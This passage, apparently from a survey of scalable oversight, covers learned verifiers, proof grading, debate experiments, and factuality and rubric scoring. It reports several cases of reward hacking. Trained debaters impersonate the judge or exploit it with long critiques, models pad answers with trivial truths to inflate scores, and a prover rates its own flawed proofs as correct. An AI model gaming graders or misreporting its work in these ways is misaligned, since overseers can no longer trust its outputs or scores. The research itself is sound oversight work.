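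A model can still be useful under this guarantee even if the verifier often rejects its outputs. If s is one in a million and the verifier accepts 10% of the model's outputs, then at most one accepted output in 100,000 is wrong.

Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For example, suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It can support this answer with the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

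In principle, the output can be much longer than a number. The main theorems assume that each input has exactly one correct output, but Amit and colleagues extend their definitions to tasks with several correct outputs and to approximate answers, such as a prime count within a fixed distance of the true one. However, somebody has to write a verifier and prove that it is sound. Amit and colleagues leave open which tasks allow this, and nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a research report is good.

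*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier learn how to question the prover. In its main example, a powerful AI writes a program, and a weaker AI must decide whether the program satisfies a plain-language description that people can't realistically turn into a formal specification. The input is both the description and the program, so this is the "Is this output acceptable?" question applied to code.

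Their definition of soundness also covers every input and every prover. It requires only that the chance of rejecting a good program and the chance of accepting a bad one add up to less than 1. A verifier that accepts good programs 30% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time would qualify, because its error rates of 70% and 20% add up to 0.9. Repeating the check can then separate good programs from bad ones.

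Training may not produce a verifier that meets this definition. Hammond and Adam-Day consider two training goals. Minimising the average error can produce a verifier that judges most programs correctly, but a prover can fool it with certain bad ones. Minimising the largest error is safer, but during training people can measure that error only on programs they have already labelled.

The 2021 result assumes that the prover always sends the same message for the same question and that the verifier mixes a set of fixed decision rules. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that without these restrictions, an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. Their own protocols let the verifier ask follow-up questions, which in theory extends the method from NP to PSPACE.

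### Grading a whole proof

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to grade the proof itself, because checking a final answer is not enough when the task is to prove a theorem. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs for them and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a mostly sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed proof.

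The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then predicts the score. Training first rewarded it according to how close its prediction was to the mathematicians' score. The verifier could still earn full reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 while inventing the errors it listed.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed errors exist and justify the score. The verifier now does roughly what Bob does in a debate, and the meta-verifier examines the errors as the judge examines those Bob names. They report that the average quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and its grades were part of the verifier's reward, so we would expect some increase even if the criticism hadn't improved.

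The model that writes the proofs also had to grade its own work. Its reward, for a response in the right format, was

0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the accuracy of the self-grade × the quality of the self-criticism).

If a proof deserves 0, the model gets up to 0.24 for giving it that score and explaining why, and nothing for rating it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Shao and colleagues added this reward because the model tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

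As the proofs improved, people needed more time to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check any errors it reported. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these errors, and a score of 1 if it confirmed none. This replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. They say the automated labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figure.

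For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then repeatedly revised the best proofs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds of revision. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

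People graded the proofs, so these results are stronger evidence than the model's scores from its own verifier. They don't measure how well the verifier would withstand a prover trained to deceive it. Running 64 checks helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. The meta-verifier doesn't help with flaws the verifier always misses, because it examines only the errors that the verifier reports.

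Two projects from 2026 look for better sources of labels. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the judgments of several language models with human audits to label proofs in a range of styles. They report that their verifier judges proofs more accurately and helps select good ones. The models may all make the same mistake, so the value of these labels depends partly on how often the audits catch such mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the formal proof language Lean to supervise the training of verifiers for proofs written in ordinary language.

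### How much depends on mathematics?

The 2024 experiment depends on known answers to teach the verifier which solutions are correct, to reward the sneaky prover for being wrong, and to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where known answers are too difficult or expensive to collect. They hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write clear solutions to other problems, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

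Proof grading relies less on known answers, because a mathematician can find a mistake without a reference solution. It still benefits from two features of mathematics. First, the proof and the problem contain almost everything the grader needs. A careful reader can use them to find a skipped case, but may have to search the literature to discover that a report on a drug left out an unfavourable trial. Second, any complete proof is acceptable, whereas two accurate reports can differ greatly in how useful they are. Rubric-based training tries to extend this kind of grading to outputs like reports by listing what a good one should contain.

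The second check is probably the easiest part to use elsewhere. A person or a model can check whether page 62 of a summary misquotes a study without knowing what the ideal summary would say. The automatic labels would be riskier to reuse. If a report is slanted but no single sentence is wrong, the verifier may find no error for the meta-verifier to confirm. Under the rule used for proofs, that report would get a perfect score, and the next verifier would be trained on it as an example of good work.

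## Language-model debates on two-option and open-ended questions

In most debate experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which the researchers know to be right. The human debates about physics and the MNIST games in which the liar had to commit to a digit both worked this way. But someone judging a report or a program rarely gets to choose between two versions knowing that one is correct.

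### Two answers, one of them right

QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Guan and Hou used, has four options per question. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) kept only the right answer and the wrong answer that had most often tempted earlier readers. They dropped questions without a tempting wrong answer. Hired writers then argued for one option each and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their option. Researchers who know the answer to a free-text question can also turn it into a two-option question by pairing that answer with a wrong one.

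Two-option questions make a debate experiment much simpler. The honest debater starts with the right answer, so nobody has to find it, and the judge can reach it by ruling out the other option. Guessing is right half the time, so if judges are right less often than that, the debates are making their answers worse.

In the first experiment, 194 judges had 90 seconds with a passage of about 5,000 words. Short extracts chosen by the writers improved the judges' accuracy, but the writers' arguments didn't. This may have been because neither writer replied to the other, so the researchers added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that the counter-arguments didn't help either.

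In later experiments, the judge could not see the passage. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

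*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much larger gains with language models as debaters, with human judges right 88% of the time. However, the judges couldn't read the passage, so part of the gain may come from the text they saw in genuine quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters had greater ability than the judges but no hidden text. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with an adviser assigned a random side, but on these tasks they did about as well by answering the question themselves.

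Some of the benefit also comes from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate to a setup in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, two advisers did as well as a debate.

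*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments such as mirror life. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, and each judge chose between them before and after reading the debate. The debaters' only advantage was that they knew more than the judges; they had no secret documents.

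| Study and judge | Hidden from the judge | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns, people | Nothing, but a five-minute limit | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Khan and colleagues, people | The passage | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, language model | The passage | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Nothing | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
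| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Nothing | 84.8% | not shown | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing | 85.3% | not shown | 78.9% |

A separate group of people heard the single adviser, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident beforehand, which may explain why the adviser didn't improve accuracy.

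Debate improved judges' accuracy, which is encouraging, but the final 57.6% is low when guessing gives 50%. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. The improvement is significant (p = 0.028), but with so few judges, the final accuracy isn't reliably better than chance. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but they report p = 1.0 for that increase. A weighted vote combining several people's verdicts was more accurate, at 65.3%.

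### Letting the AI choose its side

When researchers assign the sides, half the arguments are for answers that the AI might never have given. This can make debate seem more effective than it is. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people who couldn't program had to say which of two outputs a function would produce. The researchers dropped it mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions. Judges' success against such weak arguments doesn't show how they would do against a model that could argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

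Assigning sides can also understate how well a single adviser would perform, because it makes the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. In practice, people would normally ask an AI adviser for the answer it thinks is right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let the AI choose between the two answers. In open consultancy, it argues for its choice. In open debate, a second AI also has to defend the other answer. Judges did slightly better in open consultancy than in open debate when the AI chose correctly, but much worse when it chose wrongly.

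Whether consultancy or debate gives judges the higher average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose judges using consultancy reach the right answer 95% of the time when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong, while the figures for debate are 90% and 50%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, consultancy averages 87.5% and debate 86%. If it is right 70% of the time, consultancy averages 72.5% and debate 78%. But people need oversight mainly when the AI is wrong, and in those cases judges in this example are right far more often with debate (50%) than with consultancy (20%).

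Letting debaters choose a side is closer to the 2018 proposal, in which nobody tells them what to defend, but the right answer is still guaranteed to be among the options. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) removes this guarantee. Two models answer each question independently, and only the questions on which they disagree go to debate, so the disagreement is real but both models may be wrong.

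### When both answers are wrong

In early 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debates in which the debaters wrote their own solutions. The tasks were programming problems, which they checked by running tests, and ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a known solution. The judge saw two solutions and could accept both, one or neither.

Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. The worst result came from programming problems with GPT-5-mini as debater and the smaller GPT-5-nano as judge. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after hearing two separate advisers and 11% of the time after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

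In a two-option experiment, one of the answers is always correct, so the experiment can't show whether a judge would notice that both answers are bad or merely pick the better-sounding one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) lets the judge reject both sides, but that option is useful only if the judge takes it.

The judge in this experiment was a small model, and a stronger one might be misled less often. The debates also didn't reduce the judge's information, since it received the same two solutions in every condition. Giving it only the solutions, without arguments, worked at least as well as debate in nearly every condition.

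### One solution and one critic

The next version had a single solution and a critic who could agree or disagree with it, so the judge faced the question "Is this output acceptable?" Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Tests or a hidden solution established which answers were right. They later added mathematics problems in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*

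The judge was scored with macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. A judge who always agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on the puzzles would be correct about 61% of the time but score only 0.38.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
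| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

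In the first three rows, debate clearly beats a single adviser, and most of the improvement comes from rejecting wrong solutions. But a single critique without any replies does as well as the full debate.

Comparing debate only with consultancy overstates its benefit in mathematics. With gpt-oss, debate raised accuracy by five percentage points over consultancy, but the table shows that this is because the author's defence misled the judge in consultancy. A judge who saw only the solution did just as well as one who saw the debate.

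Elasky and colleagues found that a critique helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. On the programming problems, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The successful judges weren't very independent either. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues say the judge was probably often accepting what the critic said without checking it.

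A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate, because the critic had no reason to deceive anyone. The objection is fair if the results are treated as a test of debate's guarantees. The results are still useful to someone who wants better grades for code today, because they show that one good critique is enough.

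### Training against a critic

Debate is supposed to improve what an AI produces, so measuring the judge's accuracy is not enough. Arcadia Alignment studied this without training by generating 50 solutions to each question and selecting those the judge rated highest. On programming problems, this made the chosen solutions less accurate because the judge missed certain errors. Adding a critic reversed the effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques as well made almost no further difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions. On formal proofs, a longer exchange helped less than giving the author more time to think.

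Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the models. Alice, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, the same model with a different prompt, wrote one short critique of each. A weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer to each problem was right, and her reward was the share of votes she won. The researchers used the known answers to measure progress but not in training.

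Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her rewards kept rising. Partway through training, almost all her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without Bob. The stable accuracy matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

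Bob had to be trained alongside Alice because, in preliminary runs, fixed critics gave results no better than having no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding, but that test only involved choosing among 50 ready-made solutions. Training applies much stronger pressure and can teach Alice tricks that a fixed critic has never seen.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. He won almost every debate by writing long critiques until Kenton and colleagues limited their length. They think debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. When the judge was instead asked to choose the better of two solutions, Alice learned to exploit that comparison even faster than the judge's verdicts on single solutions.

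### From two options to a report

There are few debate experiments on open-ended outputs, and the main ones use outputs with a checkable result. A program can be long, but tests show whether it works. In the mathematics experiments, the debate was about a final answer, and a solution with bad reasoning could still count as correct. Elasky and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work, and Kenton and colleagues call the transfer to such tasks the most critical open question. The closest evidence comes from earlier studies of critiques without debate, cited by Elasky and colleagues. In these studies, AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

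The two-option results can be read optimistically, because a dispute about a report can narrow to a question such as "Did the study find 3% or 0.3%?", where one of two answers is right. A judge who settles 88% of such questions correctly, as people did in Khan and colleagues' experiment, has only about a one in 600 chance of getting 50 in a row right. But if nine judges voted on each question and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right 99.8% of the time, and all 50 verdicts would be right about 90% of the time.

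Their independence is doubtful, since all nine would read the same debate. If the critic is wrong but persuasive, most of them may agree with it.

The other difficulty is that the 88% figure is for choices between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose an AI writes an acceptable report 10% of the time, and two copies each write one. There is an 81% chance that neither report is acceptable. A judge who picks the acceptable report 88% of the time when exactly one is acceptable will get an acceptable report only about 17% of the time overall.

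That is still better than 10%, and training could build on the difference. But it would be a mistake to tell the reader of the winning report that it is 88% likely to be acceptable. To estimate that probability, researchers would have to let debaters write whole reports, include cases where every report is bad, and have experts decide, without relying on the debate, which reports are acceptable.

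## Splitting long answers into factual claims and rubric criteria

People who need to grade thousands of long answers usually have a language model make many small yes-or-no judgments, and rarely use debates. The model can extract an answer's factual claims and check each against a source, though this won't reveal what the answer leaves out. Or it can use a rubric, a list of criteria that someone has written for the question, and mark each criterion as met or unmet. This method misses any falsehood that no criterion mentions.

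Suppose a man on the blood thinner warfarin hit his head yesterday and asks an AI what he can take for the headache. The AI replies: "Avoid ibuprofen, because it raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin. Paracetamol is a common alternative. Eating a lot of leafy greens makes warfarin stronger."

This answer makes three factual claims. The last is false, because leafy greens contain vitamin K, which weakens warfarin. Checking the claims gives a score of two out of three. But the man most needs to hear that he should get an urgent medical check, since he could be bleeding inside his skull. The answer doesn't mention this, so there is no claim about it to extract.

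Now suppose a doctor has written a rubric for the question. It gives 5 points for advising an urgent check, 3 for warning against ibuprofen and 2 for suggesting a suitable painkiller. The answer scores 5 out of 10, and the grader can see that the urgent check is missing. The false sentence doesn't lower the score, because the doctor didn't expect anyone to mention leafy greens and wrote no criterion for it.

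| Version of the answer | Claims supported | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 2 of 3 | 50% |
| Without the false sentence | 2 of 2 | 50% |
| With a sentence advising an urgent check | 3 of 4 | 100% |
| With both changes | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The second version gets a perfect score for its claims, although it could lead to the man's death. The third gets a perfect rubric score, although it gives him false information about his medicine. The doctor could add the criterion "The answer contains no false statements", but the grader would have to find and check every claim in the answer to judge it.

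### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the standard version of claim checking. They found that even single sentences were often partly right, with 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixing supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is

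(number of atomic facts the source supports) / (number of atomic facts in the answer),

averaged over the questions the model doesn't decline to answer.

Min and colleagues tested this on biographies of 183 people, using Wikipedia as the source. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 atomic facts each, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. Having people check a biography cost about $4, so they also built an automatic version, whose estimates of a model's score were off by less than 2%. Facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than facts near the beginning. Although the models are long out of date, this finding still matters because a model's accuracy on short answers may overstate its accuracy on long ones.

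The score assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact is equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly fit these assumptions. Medical advice fits much less well, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date of discovery.

They also acknowledged that the score measures precision but not recall, meaning that it checks whether what the model wrote is right but not whether the model wrote enough. SAFE, a method from 2024, deals with part of this problem. It checks claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague claims so that they make sense on their own, and drops claims that aren't relevant to the question. Its final score also depends on how many supported claims the answer contains. If an answer makes T claims, S of them are supported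 and readers want K, then

precision = S/T, recall = min(1, S/K),

and the score, called F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. An answer with ten claims, all of them true, has perfect precision but scores only 27% when K is 64.

Scores depend heavily on K. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K set to 64 and 66.4 with K set to 178. K sets how many true claims an answer should contain, but not which ones. With K set to 64, an AI could tell the man on warfarin 64 true things about painkillers and get full marks for recall without telling him to see a doctor.

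### How reliable are the verdicts?

The language model may split the answer badly, which introduces errors before anyone checks a fact. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared automatic splits of two sentences with splits made by hand and found that the automatic ones missed many sub-claims. For example, the methods always attached the date or place to the claim that Alfred Hitchcock had died. If the date were wrong, a checker would reject the whole claim and give no credit for the correct part.

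Later methods try to extract better claims. VeriScore (2024) keeps only claims that a search could verify and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret each one. *TriQua* (2026) also gives the model the question, so that a one-name answer can become a full claim. But when Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

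They also had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The two agreed on only 78% of the claims, which is a problem for the assumption that support is beyond dispute. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, because often the search hasn't found the evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the whole web, precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers.

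An acceptance is much stronger evidence, but even if each accepted claim has a 97% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with 50 accepted claims is entirely true only about 22% of the time.

FActScore reports a percentage, so its users must decide whether 90%, for example, is good enough. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported claims, instructs the model to split a claim into components and reject it if the source fails to support even one. This stricter rule is closer to a yes-or-no verdict on the whole text.

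### True claims that tell a false story

A text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike is violent, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A retelling that mentions the outing first makes it sound as though Amy provoked the violence. Each event happened, so a method that checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong.

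To measure the effect, the researchers had a language model retell the events from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in a false order. They then tested whether evaluation methods scored the correct summaries higher than the misleading ones. They report the results as AUC, the chance that a method ranks a correct text above a misleading one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
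| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% |
| Best method that checks sentences separately | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text | 64.2% |

FActScore did no better than guessing at detecting the false order of events. GPT-4o-mini, the same model FActScore used to check facts, did much better when given the whole text. A current model would probably beat 64% that way, but using one in FActScore wouldn't help much, because FActScore discards the order of events before checking any facts.

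Zheng and colleagues also built a method that checks both the events and their order. It beat the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points. But it wouldn't catch a report whose emphasis is slanted even though every event is in the right order.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of those methods. They check only a text's statements, but a reader can infer more from the text than those statements logically imply. The survey also found no work giving a condition that guarantees splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth. In the terms Li and colleagues use for debate, nobody has shown that the aggregator is valid, so even correct verdicts on all the atoms might not give the correct verdict on the text.

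### Padding an answer with trivial truths

It is also easy to raise a factuality score without adding any useful information. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that says "Biden is a human" ten times could get a perfect score.

Two small language models were trained to write biographies that either stated the obvious or kept repeating easy facts. Core, a filter built in the same work, keeps only informative claims that don't overlap. It weights each claim by −log p, where p is the probability that the claim is true given only trivial background, such as that the subject is a person. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight among those in which no claim implies another.

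| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat easy facts | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-2, from 2019, has far less factual knowledge than Mistral, but it beat Mistral's ordinary biographies on both scores by stating the obvious. SAFE's relevance check didn't prevent this, presumably because "He is a football player" is relevant to a footballer's biography. Core lowered the inflated scores and barely changed the ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues caution that Core may not stop other ways of gaming the score.

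Jiang and colleagues trained their models to write this way on purpose, but it can also happen by accident. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore's verdicts as a training reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it didn't have details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

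They tried to prevent this by rewarding three things at once. For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

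| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o prefers the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

By the first two measures, the reward for precision and detail worked best. But GPT-4o judged the resulting answers the worst, and Chen and colleagues found that the trained model had padded them with general statements that had little to do with the question. Replacing the detail term with the relevance term lowered precision by a few points compared with the best version, but GPT-4o judged the answers better than the original ones. Chen and colleagues did not have people check these results.

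Leaving out the reward for detail can cause the opposite problem. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to avoid errors by giving short, uninformative answers. Rewarding them for more claims made the answers longer but also gave the lowest accuracy of the approaches tested on three benchmarks.

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported an attempt to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including the one from Chen and colleagues. They trained the same base model with each method and tested all five in the same way, and none improved substantially on the base model. For Chen and colleagues' method, they ran only a tenth of the original training and updated far fewer of the model's parameters, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one.

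The finding about padding is more robust, since it appeared with every method that produced long answers. About two-fifths of those answers contained true but off-topic claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions. The real effect is probably smaller, because people agreed with the filter on only 55% of the claims it removed.

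### Writing a rubric

With a rubric, somebody decides what a good answer should contain before seeing the answer. Experts can write the criteria, but this is slow. The medical training set in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) has 12,519 questions, each with its own rubric. For training sets of this size, people often have a language model write the criteria.

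Criteria can be specific to one question, like "Advises an urgent medical check after the head injury", or general, like "Is well organised". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that specific criteria a grader can verify would be ideal, but general ones end up in training sets because it is hard to write specific ones for every question. A model can learn to satisfy "Is well organised" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the question is.

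Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something the answer should not do. In the simplest case, where all weights are positive, the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Researchers handle negative criteria in at least two ways. Suppose we add a criterion to the warfarin rubric that takes away 5 points for telling the man to wait and see. Mahmoud and colleagues give credit for avoiding a bad behaviour, so the formula is

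(weights of good criteria met + weights of bad behaviours avoided) / (total of all weights, ignoring signs).

The original answer gets (3 + 2 + 5)/15, or 67%. An empty answer gets 5/15, or 33%, for not telling the man to wait. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead subtracts penalties, divides by the total of the positive weights and sets negative results to zero. By that formula, the original answer gets 50% and the empty one gets 0%. Both formulas rank answers in the same order, except among those the second scores at zero, but a score of 33% means little unless we know which formula produced it.

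The grader is usually a language model, and the choice of model matters. Mahmoud and colleagues tested several graders on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They compared each grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Grader | Agreement, medical | Medical verdicts wrongly "met" | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% |
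| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% |

If errors are independent, GPT-OSS-120B would judge every criterion in a 20-criterion medical rubric correctly about 19% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini about 2%. The errors also tend to favor the answer being graded. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's mistakes were unmet criteria it marked as met, so bad answers benefit most.

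The reference verdicts have errors too. The three frontier models had macro-F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.81 against human graders, which Mahmoud and colleagues say is within the range of agreement that HealthBench reports between human graders. A better language model might not raise these scores much, since people disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

### HealthBench and PaperBench

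HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions. Physicians wrote its criteria. Some apply to a single question and cover what a good answer should contain. Others, called consensus criteria, apply across many questions and are used to judge whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person asking. One of these is that the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

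The warfarin answer shows why it helps to have both. A long rubric for that question might include the correct dose of paracetamol, the symptoms of bleeding in the brain and a reminder to keep a list of medicines. An answer could cover most of these without making clear that the man should go to hospital today.

A harder subset, HealthBench-Hard, has 1,000 questions. The small open models that researchers use in training experiments do poorly even on the full benchmark. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the untrained 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 scored 26.1% and 31.4%. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, and evaluations of frontier models on HealthBench now penalize length.

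PaperBench applies the same idea to a much larger output. An AI agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper by writing the code and running the experiments. The rubric is a tree that divides the whole task into smaller and smaller requirements, until those at the ends are specific enough for a yes-or-no judgment. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it.

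This looks like the tree of sub-claims in a recursive debate, but each split passes a fraction up the tree instead of a yes or no. Suppose a task has three equally weighted parts: writing the code, running it and getting results that match the paper. An agent that does the first two perfectly but gets entirely different results scores 67%. That score is useful for comparing agents, but we can't tell from it whether the agent reproduced the paper.

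Averaging also gives each requirement in a deep tree very little weight. In a tree with three levels and ten equally weighted parts per branch, each requirement at the bottom is worth 0.1% of the total. One of them might check that the agent kept the test data out of training. An agent that failed only this requirement would score 99.9%, although its results would be worthless.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

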